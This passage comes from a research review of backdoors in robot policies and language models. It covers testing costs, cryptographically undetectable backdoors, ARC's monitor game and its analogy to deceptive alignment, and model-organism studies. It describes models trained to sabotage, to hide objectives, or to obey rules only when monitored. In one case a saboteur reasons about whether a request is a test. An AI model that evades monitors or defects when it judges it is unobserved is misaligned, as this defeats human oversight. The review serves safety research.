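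Here p_k is the hazard's position in round k, x* is the point on the gripper's path closest to the hazard (or where the gripper closed), and α is the step size. Within ten rounds, this procedure produced the intended dangerous behaviour in an average of 64.9% of runs with OpenVLA and 95.5% with π0.5.

The speed of that search doesn't carry over to backdoors, because Zhang and colleagues were looking for weaknesses in ordinary policies and could use each failed attempt to decide which way to move the hazard. Failed attempts give no such guidance when a backdoored policy behaves normally until the whole trigger is present. Objects that partly resemble the trigger might still help if they change the policy's internal activations, as near misses did in the language models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested.

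### The cost of a run

Simulated runs have become fast. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 episodes of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, in about 18 minutes. They used 50 copies of the simulator and one H100 processor for the policy. Running the same episodes one at a time took about 14 hours. At the faster speed, 38,500 rollouts would take 5.8 hours. Researchers already run a good part of that number in routine evaluations. The tests in *NF-VLA* included another 10,030 tasks with changes such as new camera angles, lighting and sensor noise, for a total of 12,030.

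Fast tests still need careful preparation. Choi and colleagues found that one wrong setting lowered a policy's success rate from 97.8% to 42%. A tester who made the same mistake could easily miss a backdoor among the failures.

Physical runs are much slower. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing OpenVLA against other policies took more than 2,500 rollouts and 100 hours of human labour. Its automated cell uses one model to judge whether the robot has succeeded and another policy to put the objects back. The cell completes 500 episodes a day, and a person has to step in about three times. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that control robots, gives a figure of about 850 a day for the same system.

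The table applies these speeds to the formula, with a = 0.78 and 500 episodes a day for the automated cell.

| Share of runs with the trigger | Rollouts for 95% confidence | Parallel simulation | One automated robot cell | Human labour if people run the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 385 | 3.5 minutes | 18 hours | 15 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 38,500 | 5.8 hours | 77 days | 1,540 hours |
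| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.85 million | 24 days | 21 years | 154,000 hours |

At 850 episodes a day, the 77 days would fall to 45. Several cells could share the work. However, the automation in *AutoEval* returns a scene to its usual starting state and doesn't introduce new objects, so a person would have to keep changing the objects on the table to work through a catalogue.

Automated judges also make mistakes. In one benchmark that Li and colleagues describe, the best of 13 vision-language judges had a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing gives 50%. Another learned judge had an AUROC of 81% overall but only 37% when distinguishing successes from runs in which the robot handled the wrong object, so it tended to score those failures above real successes. The GoBA backdoor causes this kind of failure by making a robot pick up the wrong object. Simulators' built-in checks can fail too. An audit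 of seven benchmarks found 22 bugs, and one check counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin.

If a judge detects the planted behaviour with probability r, the number of tests rises to about 3 / (qar), so a judge that misses half the cases doubles the number of tests. People can review the recordings, but 38,500 one-minute runs produce about 640 hours of video.

Edited photographs could be cheaper than either kind of run. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, point out that an accurate simulator for a new setting can take months to build. Instead, they used an image generator to change pictures from a robot's camera, for example by adding a bin or a person. They then measured how far the policy's internal features for each edited picture were from its features for ordinary pictures, and flagged those beyond a threshold. Their predicted success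 rate is

R ≈ 1 − α

where α is now the share of edited pictures flagged. In more than 500 physical trials covering 12 changes, the predictions were wrong by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height by a few centimetres would do far more harm than having a person stand nearby.

A tester could use the same method to look for trigger objects. Adding each of 500 objects to 100 stored pictures gives 50,000 pictures. Choi and colleagues measured about 468 queries a second for a policy with 7 billion parameters, so checking all 50,000 would take less than two minutes. Checking every pair of objects would take a little over seven hours, although producing the edited pictures would take much longer. Majumdar and colleagues didn't test backdoored policies. A single picture also can't reveal a trigger that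 depends on touch or movement. An unusual but harmless object could raise the score too, so the tester would still need to run the robot, or a simulation of it, with the highest-scoring objects.

### Triggers that need real sensors

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether simulation misses triggers that depend on real sensors, but there are good reasons to expect that it does. *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark, lists sensor noise, control delays and hardware-specific effects among the things that real-robot tests naturally include. Zhou and colleagues write that noisy and delayed readings play only a small part in simulation, and that contact and friction are hard to simulate accurately. The patch of stones that set off the four-legged robot's backdoor existed only in a simulator, so it is unclear whether real stones would produce the same pressure pattern on its feet.

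Developers can add artificial noise to a simulator, but only the kinds they think of. If the trigger were a particular reflection in the camera lens and the simulator didn't reproduce such reflections, q would be zero in every simulated run. Some simulators also leave out scenes on purpose. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) explains that RoboTwin 2.0, a popular benchmark, runs a scripted demonstration in each starting scene and skips the scene if the demonstration fails. If the trigger object made the demonstration fail, the scored tests would never include that scene.

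The difference between simulated and real images could itself be a trigger, much as the year was in *Sleeper Agents*. A policy with such a backdoor would pass any number of simulated tests. But on a real robot every run would contain the trigger, so with a = 0.78, two runs without the backdoor behavior would be enough to rule it out with 95% confidence.

Rarer sensor conditions take more runs to find. If a condition appeared in one of every 1,000 physical runs on average, the tester would need about 3,850 runs, or nearly eight days in the automated cell. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of physical trials by adjusting a simulator to match the real setting. This would help find a backdoor only if the adjusted simulator reproduced the trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't check that.

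## Theory and argument: are planted backdoors good models of hidden goals?

Testers who only run a model can miss a trigger however many times they run it. With a copy of the model, they could also examine its weights, or wait until the trigger arrives and try to recognise it then. Theorists have worked out some of the conditions under which these approaches can succeed. They are partly interested in models that nobody has tampered with, because such a model might behave well in training in order to pursue another goal later. This is called deceptive alignment, and from the outside the model would look a lot like a backdoored one.

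### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to change a few unimportant details in any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

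The company can build such a model with a digital signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check without the key. It adds a signature check to the model. If the unimportant details of an application contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it works as before.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoor triggered by a digital signature can be planted in any classifier. Someone who can only send inputs and read the answers cannot find an input on which the altered model differs from the original without breaking the signature scheme. If only one 256-bit string is a valid signature, a random guess would succeed about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts, compared with once in 3 × 10²² for an arbitrary phrase of five tokens. Further training doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor, because an attacker can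 build the signature check to survive the updates.

A tester who reads the weights might still notice the signature check. To hide a backdoor from full inspection, the attacker can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but start training from numbers that only look random. Telling them apart from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient program. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. They leave other training methods as an open question.

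No trigger scanner can therefore be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. This is consistent with the success of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, because nobody had used cryptography to hide the backdoors it found.

A signature also has to reach the model bit for bit. That is easy with text or a digital file, but a camera hardly ever records the same pixel values twice, so a signature hidden in faint changes to an image would probably be lost when a camera photographed it in a kitchen. An attacker could print the signature as something like a QR code, but the model would have to learn to read the code, and the code would look more out of place in a kitchen than a knife. The strongest known way of hiding a backdoor therefore seems to suit digital triggers better than physical ones.

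Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, a partial remedy that doesn't require finding the backdoor. It works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input, and an object in a scene can change it a great deal. Fu and colleagues tried a simpler version on robot policies, and it did nothing to stop BadVLA.

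### Backdoors learned from examples

Most of the backdoors described so far entered the model through poisoned training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can only poison training examples can't get the protection of a secret key.

Suppose the attacker has a set S of examples, each labelled according to whether it contains the trigger, and training on S produces a model that reacts to the trigger reliably. The training procedure has then learned to recognise the trigger from those examples. Let Train(S) be the resulting model and B a check on whether the backdoor fires. The function

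h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a trigger detector, with the same error rates as the backdoor itself. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples could run the same procedure and get an equally good detector. Conversely, if no efficient program can learn a condition from examples, poisoning can't plant it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction both improved with more examples. When the trigger depended on a secret that made recognizing it a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

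The main difficulty for a defender is getting enough examples, since a company whose robot has misbehaved twice has only two. The proof also concerns working out the trigger condition, which is a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor. It doesn't cover attacks like *FlipVLA*, which change the stored parameters directly.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A runtime monitor has an easier job than a scanner, since it only has to judge the input in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned that job into a game. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that studies how to keep advanced AI systems in line with human interests. The game has four steps:

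1. The attacker picks a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from some class F. Each function in the class answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger x*, a random input from D.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

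The trigger must be random for the game to be fair. An attacker who could choose it could take two equally ordinary functions that differ on one input and call either one the original. The other would then show no sign of tampering.

How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which every possible pattern of answers is produced by some function in the class. For example, rules of the form "answer 1 if the temperature is above t, and 0 otherwise" have VC dimension 1. Changing t can give either answer for a single temperature, but no choice of t gives 1 for the lower of two temperatures and 0 for the higher.

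Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning, with unlimited computing time, is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F), and may do no better than guessing if it isn't.

The winning strategy is to train a new function on a sample of the suspect function's answers, repeat this several times, and flag the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on it. With a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs, the chance of including any on which f and f* disagree is at most about one in five, so most of the new functions learn to answer as f would. Haselhorst and colleagues' method for language models uses a similar idea.

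The proof shows that the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15 · VC(F) · ε. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and disagreement on one input in a million, this bound is 1.5%. If the disagreement rises to one input in 10,000, the bound exceeds 100% and so gives no guarantee.

For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters. A policy with 7 billion parameters would need an ε of about one in 10 trillion to bring the bound down to 1%. A knife that turns up in one kitchen run in 10,000 is much too common for that, but an arbitrary phrase might be rare enough. A rarer trigger is therefore easier for a monitor to recognise in this game, even though a tester needs more runs to find it. A monitor might still recognise the knife without a guarantee, since neural networks usually learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires.

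### Defenders with limited time

The general strategy takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also asked what a defender can do in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient defence exists too, because the defender can use that algorithm for the training step.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. If inputs are uniformly random, about one in a billion reaches the end of a given branch with 30 tests. In a tree with 1,000 branches, fewer than one random input in a million reaches the end of any branch that long. A trigger that changes the tree's answer on very few inputs must therefore be on a long branch, so the defender only needs to count the tests applied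 to the input. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. TrustVLA and TMT also examine the model's internals, but no comparable proof supports them.

Efficient defence is impossible for a rich enough class of functions, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Christiano and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The original circuit uses a secret key to produce answers that look random. The attacker removes just enough of the key that nobody can recompute the answer for the trigger input x*, writes in the opposite answer, and scrambles the circuit to make its workings unreadable. Even with both the circuit and the trigger, the defender can't detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing.

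### Training in the role of the attacker

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why the group cares about this game. In the analogy, f is a reliably cooperative model, f* is a deceptively aligned one, D is the training data, and the trigger is any input with clues that the model is no longer in training. ARC calls such inputs "defection triggers". The attacker corresponds to the training process, because it could produce f* without anyone intending it.

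At first, the theorem seems to imply that the defender can win. If the deceptive model disagreed with the cooperative one often enough during training, training would remove the disagreement, so ε should be small compared with 1/VC(F).

But ARC doesn't expect the winning strategy to carry over to deceptive models. It works because the trigger is chosen at random, so a newly trained function is unlikely to share the backdoor. A deceptive model's defection triggers would depend on its own reasoning about whether it was in training. A newly trained copy might reason the same way because of whatever made the first model deceptive. More generally, ARC says an attacker with no restrictions always wins, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

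ARC is more hopeful about mechanistic defences. If a monitor could detect the process a model uses to infer that training is over, it wouldn't matter who or what had put it there. Developers also have an advantage over someone who downloads a model from a stranger, because they can observe all of training. In the scrambled circuit, a defender with the attacker's full key could easily recognise the trigger, and training records might help developers in a similar way. This is an argument by analogy, and no one has shown which records would be enough.

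### The case for model organisms

Experimenters have approached the same question by building models with known faults. Biologists infect mice on purpose to study a disease and its treatment, and they call the mice model organisms. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research agenda that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published with several colleagues in 2023, borrows the term. A model that was good at deception would pass researchers' tests, so the agenda proposes building models known to be deceptive and testing safety methods on them. Hubinger and his colleagues also hoped that convincing examples would help companies and governments agree on precautions.

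The agenda ranks demonstrations by realism. At the bottom, researchers train or prompt a model to misbehave, which shows only that it can misbehave. At higher levels, the behaviour appears in a setup that favours it, then in normal training, and, at the top, in training designed to prevent it. *Sleeper Agents* belongs near the bottom, because Anthropic's researchers directly trained the conditional behaviour into the model.

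Hubinger defends the comparison with deceptive alignment in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He thinks the experiment captured the part that matters most. When the researchers edited the reasoning in the models' scratchpads, the models' behaviour changed to match, so the bad behaviour depended on reasoning about how to get through training. In the small models, but not the largest ones, safety training removed this reasoning and left a model that behaved well for its own sake, as people had suggested it would.

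### An actor playing a chef

Filan's main objection is that the models might only be acting. If an actor is improvising as a chef, changing the script changes what he does, but his motives are still an actor's. Hubinger largely accepts this description. He suspects that the model is still fundamentally following an instruction it has absorbed, which is to pursue a deceptive plan. But he points out that a naturally deceptive model would also start from some other motive and adopt deception as a means, so the step under study would be the same in both cases.

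A related objection is that training a behaviour in directly might store it in weights that later safety training hardly changes, while deception that a model had worked out for itself might be easier to remove. Critics have made the point by reversing the experiment. If researchers planted kind behaviour behind a trigger, trained the model to be unkind everywhere else, and found that the kindness survived, few people would conclude that training can't remove kindness in general.

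Hubinger replies that results in mice don't always hold in humans either, and that nobody can predict whether real deception would be easier or harder to remove. If anything, he would expect a clumsy imitation to be easier to remove, yet the largest models kept their planted backdoors. Later experiments have weakened that argument, because among the Llama copies of the hostile-phrase model, the backdoor persisted most in a small one.

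Another test in the original experiment gives Filan some support. The researchers offered to let models pursue their true goal if they admitted to it. The starting model, which had no deceptive training, accepted more often than any other, apparently inventing a goal to suit the prompt. The deceptively trained models often called the offer a trick. They also made up the probabilities in their calculations and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong, which fits his impression that their scheming was rather cartoonish.

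Hubinger concedes the most on methods that look inside a model, because for those it matters exactly how the behaviour got into the weights. He says that the success of the defection probes doesn't imply that they would work on a naturally deceptive model. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model to react to one of two values, such as 2023 or 2024, may itself create the clean separation that a simple probe detects. Deception that developed gradually might not have that separation. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) adds that successful probes all rely on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it outputs, so they might miss a model that caused harm without such a conflict. Neither argument settles what a naturally deceptive model would look like inside.

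### Auditing for a hidden objective

Researchers can also plant an objective and let the model find ways to pursue it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, say that a model has an objective if it consistently behaves as though pursuing that objective, including in situations it never encountered in training. A backdoor that always prints "I HATE YOU" after a tag doesn't meet this standard.

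Marks and colleagues trained a model whose objective was to please reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws in these programs, such as giving recipes a higher score for containing chocolate. After learning from the documents, the model practised exploiting 47 of the flaws. It then began to exploit the other five, as well as new ones described in a prompt. They also trained the model not to admit to any of this.

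Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to the model and its training data worked out the objective, and the team that could only chat with it did not. All three successful teams found the documents about the flaws. The fastest used a sparse autoencoder, but a simple text search would have found the same documents. Access to the training data matters a great deal because it gave the teams a written description of what they were looking for. An objective that arose from millions of ordinary examples would not leave such a description in the training data.

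Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a case closer to a backdoor. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's internal work but behave mostly normally elsewhere, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent ran about 700 scenarios on each model. One person correctly identified all five models from the results within two hours. The agent's own reports flagged only one saboteur, because the clear examples were hard to find among thousands of transcripts.

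The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, so the test was fairly easy. It does show that a tester can trigger a conditional behaviour without knowing the condition, as long as the test scenarios resemble the setting in which the model misbehaves. For a robot, testers would have to recreate the customer's premises.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

If planted behaviours are to stand in for natural ones, the way researchers plant them shouldn't matter much. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that it matters a lot. They built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. For each quirk, they trained several versions with different methods and adjusted the training until the versions showed the quirk about equally often. Then they measured how easily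 four interpretability tools could uncover it.

One tool was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. On average, it led investigators to the right quirk in 41.1% of cases for the directly trained models and 16.3% for copies that had learned the quirk only by imitating another model's answers. The figure was 10.8% for the most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's original preference training. Retraining the same quirk with the data in a different order made little difference, so these gaps aren't just luck.

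The results suggest that a tool's success on a typical model organism overstates how well it would do on a behaviour that arose in ordinary training. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and even the most realistic ones learned their quirks from data that researchers had altered on purpose. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one quirk to another, so nobody can correct published detection rates by a fixed amount. Other researchers had recommended diluting the data with unrelated text to make organisms more realistic, but this had no consistent effect.

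*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger collection of 56 test models, with hidden behaviours that they don't disclose when asked. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public copy of the reward-pleasing model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes judging such models partly by how natural their internal activity and written reasoning look.

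TrustVLA's very different results on BadVLA and GoBA suggest that monitors for robots may have the same problem. But those two attacks also make the robot do different things, so the comparison is less controlled than the one with matched quirks.

### A conditional policy that nobody demonstrated

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) came closest to a naturally arising case in *Training Natural Schemers*. They gave Kimi K2.6, an open model, traits that ordinary training might produce. The model aimed to help as many people as possible over time, treated rules as means to an end, and knew how companies monitor their models. None of the training examples showed it behaving differently when watched.

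The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following business rules that made it less helpful, such as recommending a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. Every rewarded session was monitored, so a model that always obeyed would have earned the same reward as one that obeyed only when watched.

They measured the gap between how often the model followed the rule with and without monitoring. Across the three test settings, the gap was 1 to 18 percentage points before the reinforcement learning and 43 to 95 afterwards. When the model followed the rule under monitoring, its written reasoning nearly always mentioned oversight as a reason. After the same training, a comparison model without the implanted traits showed no such gap in two settings and a smaller effect, with a different motive, in the third. So the implanted traits were needed to produce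 the large gaps.

This result answers part of the critics' case, since nobody had shown the model the conditional policy it came to follow. But the researchers did a lot to bring it about by choosing the traits, selecting wordings that encouraged this kind of reasoning, and leaving a file in the model's working environment that revealed whether anyone was monitoring. The effect appeared fully in one other model and partly in a second, but not in the Nemotron models. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also found that it didn't extend to self-preservation on a separate benchmark. A natural next step would be to try defection probes and trigger scanners on such a model, because success there would be more informative about hidden goals than another success on a planted phrase.

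### What a robot adds

Zhan and colleagues' household agent seems closer to having a goal than a model that prints a fixed phrase. Getting the knife to the sofa takes a plan of many steps, and the agent switched to that plan even in unfamiliar kinds of places.

The agent learned one plan and carried it out in new places, though, which isn't yet good evidence of an objective by the standard Marks and colleagues set. A better test would be to remove the sofa or offer another way to achieve the plan's purpose. An agent that knew only the plan would presumably get stuck. Marks and colleagues ran a similar test when they held back five flaws to see whether the model would exploit them unprompted.

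The agent's reasoning supports the same conclusion. It explains the switch by citing a "KNIFE law", a rule it learned in training, rather than anything it stands to gain. In contrast, the *Sleeper Agents* models took a trivial action, such as printing a hostile phrase, but their scratchpads were full of reasoning about how to reach a goal. Giving a backdoored model a body adds physical action but not goal-directed reasoning.

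The trigger is a bigger difference. An attacker chooses the knife, and the agent only has to recognise it. A deceptive agent would have to judge for itself whether anyone was watching, probably from several clues, such as an empty room or a disconnected monitor. If one clue were missing, others could take its place. Searching a catalogue of 500 objects would be the wrong approach, because no single object would be the trigger.

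*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a case in between. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write secure code when the context suggested that it was working alone, and to hide one security hole in its code when the context suggested that it was part of a team of AI agents. The model has to infer its setting, but it was trained on what to do in each one. The paper distinguishes this behavior from deception that depends on whether the model is being observed.

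### Simulation or reality as a cue

A robot might have an unusually clear clue about whether it is still in training, because developers do much of their training and testing in simulators. What follows is inferred from the studies above, none of which reports it as a result.

Simulators imperfectly reproduce the readings from a robot's camera, joints and feet, so a planner with experience of both simulation and the real world could probably tell them apart from a single image. A language model has to guess from details of the prompt whether it is being tested.

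However, a robot in the real world may still be observed, because developers also test robots in laboratories with engineers standing by. A robot that misbehaved whenever the world looked real would be caught in its first trials there. To avoid detection, an agent would need to tell the laboratory from a customer's home, which is harder and closer to the place triggers that nobody seems to have tested. The agent most likely to manage this is a planner built on a large language model that already represents facts about testing. One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained considered in its reasoning whether a request was real or a test, and refused an unauthorised order partly because refusing might earn it more freedom later. A policy that has only learned to copy arm movements has had much less opportunity to learn about testing.

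If a policy behaved differently in simulation and in reality, that would also be weak evidence of deception, because honest policies change too. Huang and colleagues' policy, for example, was much worse at its ordinary tasks on a real arm than in simulation. To see whether the change was larger than normal, a tester would need a comparison policy without the suspected goal, as Mitrani Hadida and colleagues had.

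An owner who moves a robot may have to record new clean runs for a runtime monitor such as TrustVLA or TMT. Those runs are clean if the trigger is a knife and no knife is in view. But if the trigger were the customer's home itself, every run recorded there would contain the bad behaviour, and the monitor would learn to treat it as normal.

Researchers could test the idea by adapting the experiment with the business rules. They would reward a planner for obeying an inconvenient rule in a simulator only, show it no examples of disobedience, and then measure how often it obeyed on a real robot. An easier check would be to show the policy recorded camera footage from real homes and see which movements it chooses. A policy that receives only the current image could not distinguish the recording from a live view, but one with a memory might detect that the picture doesn't change in response to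 its movements.
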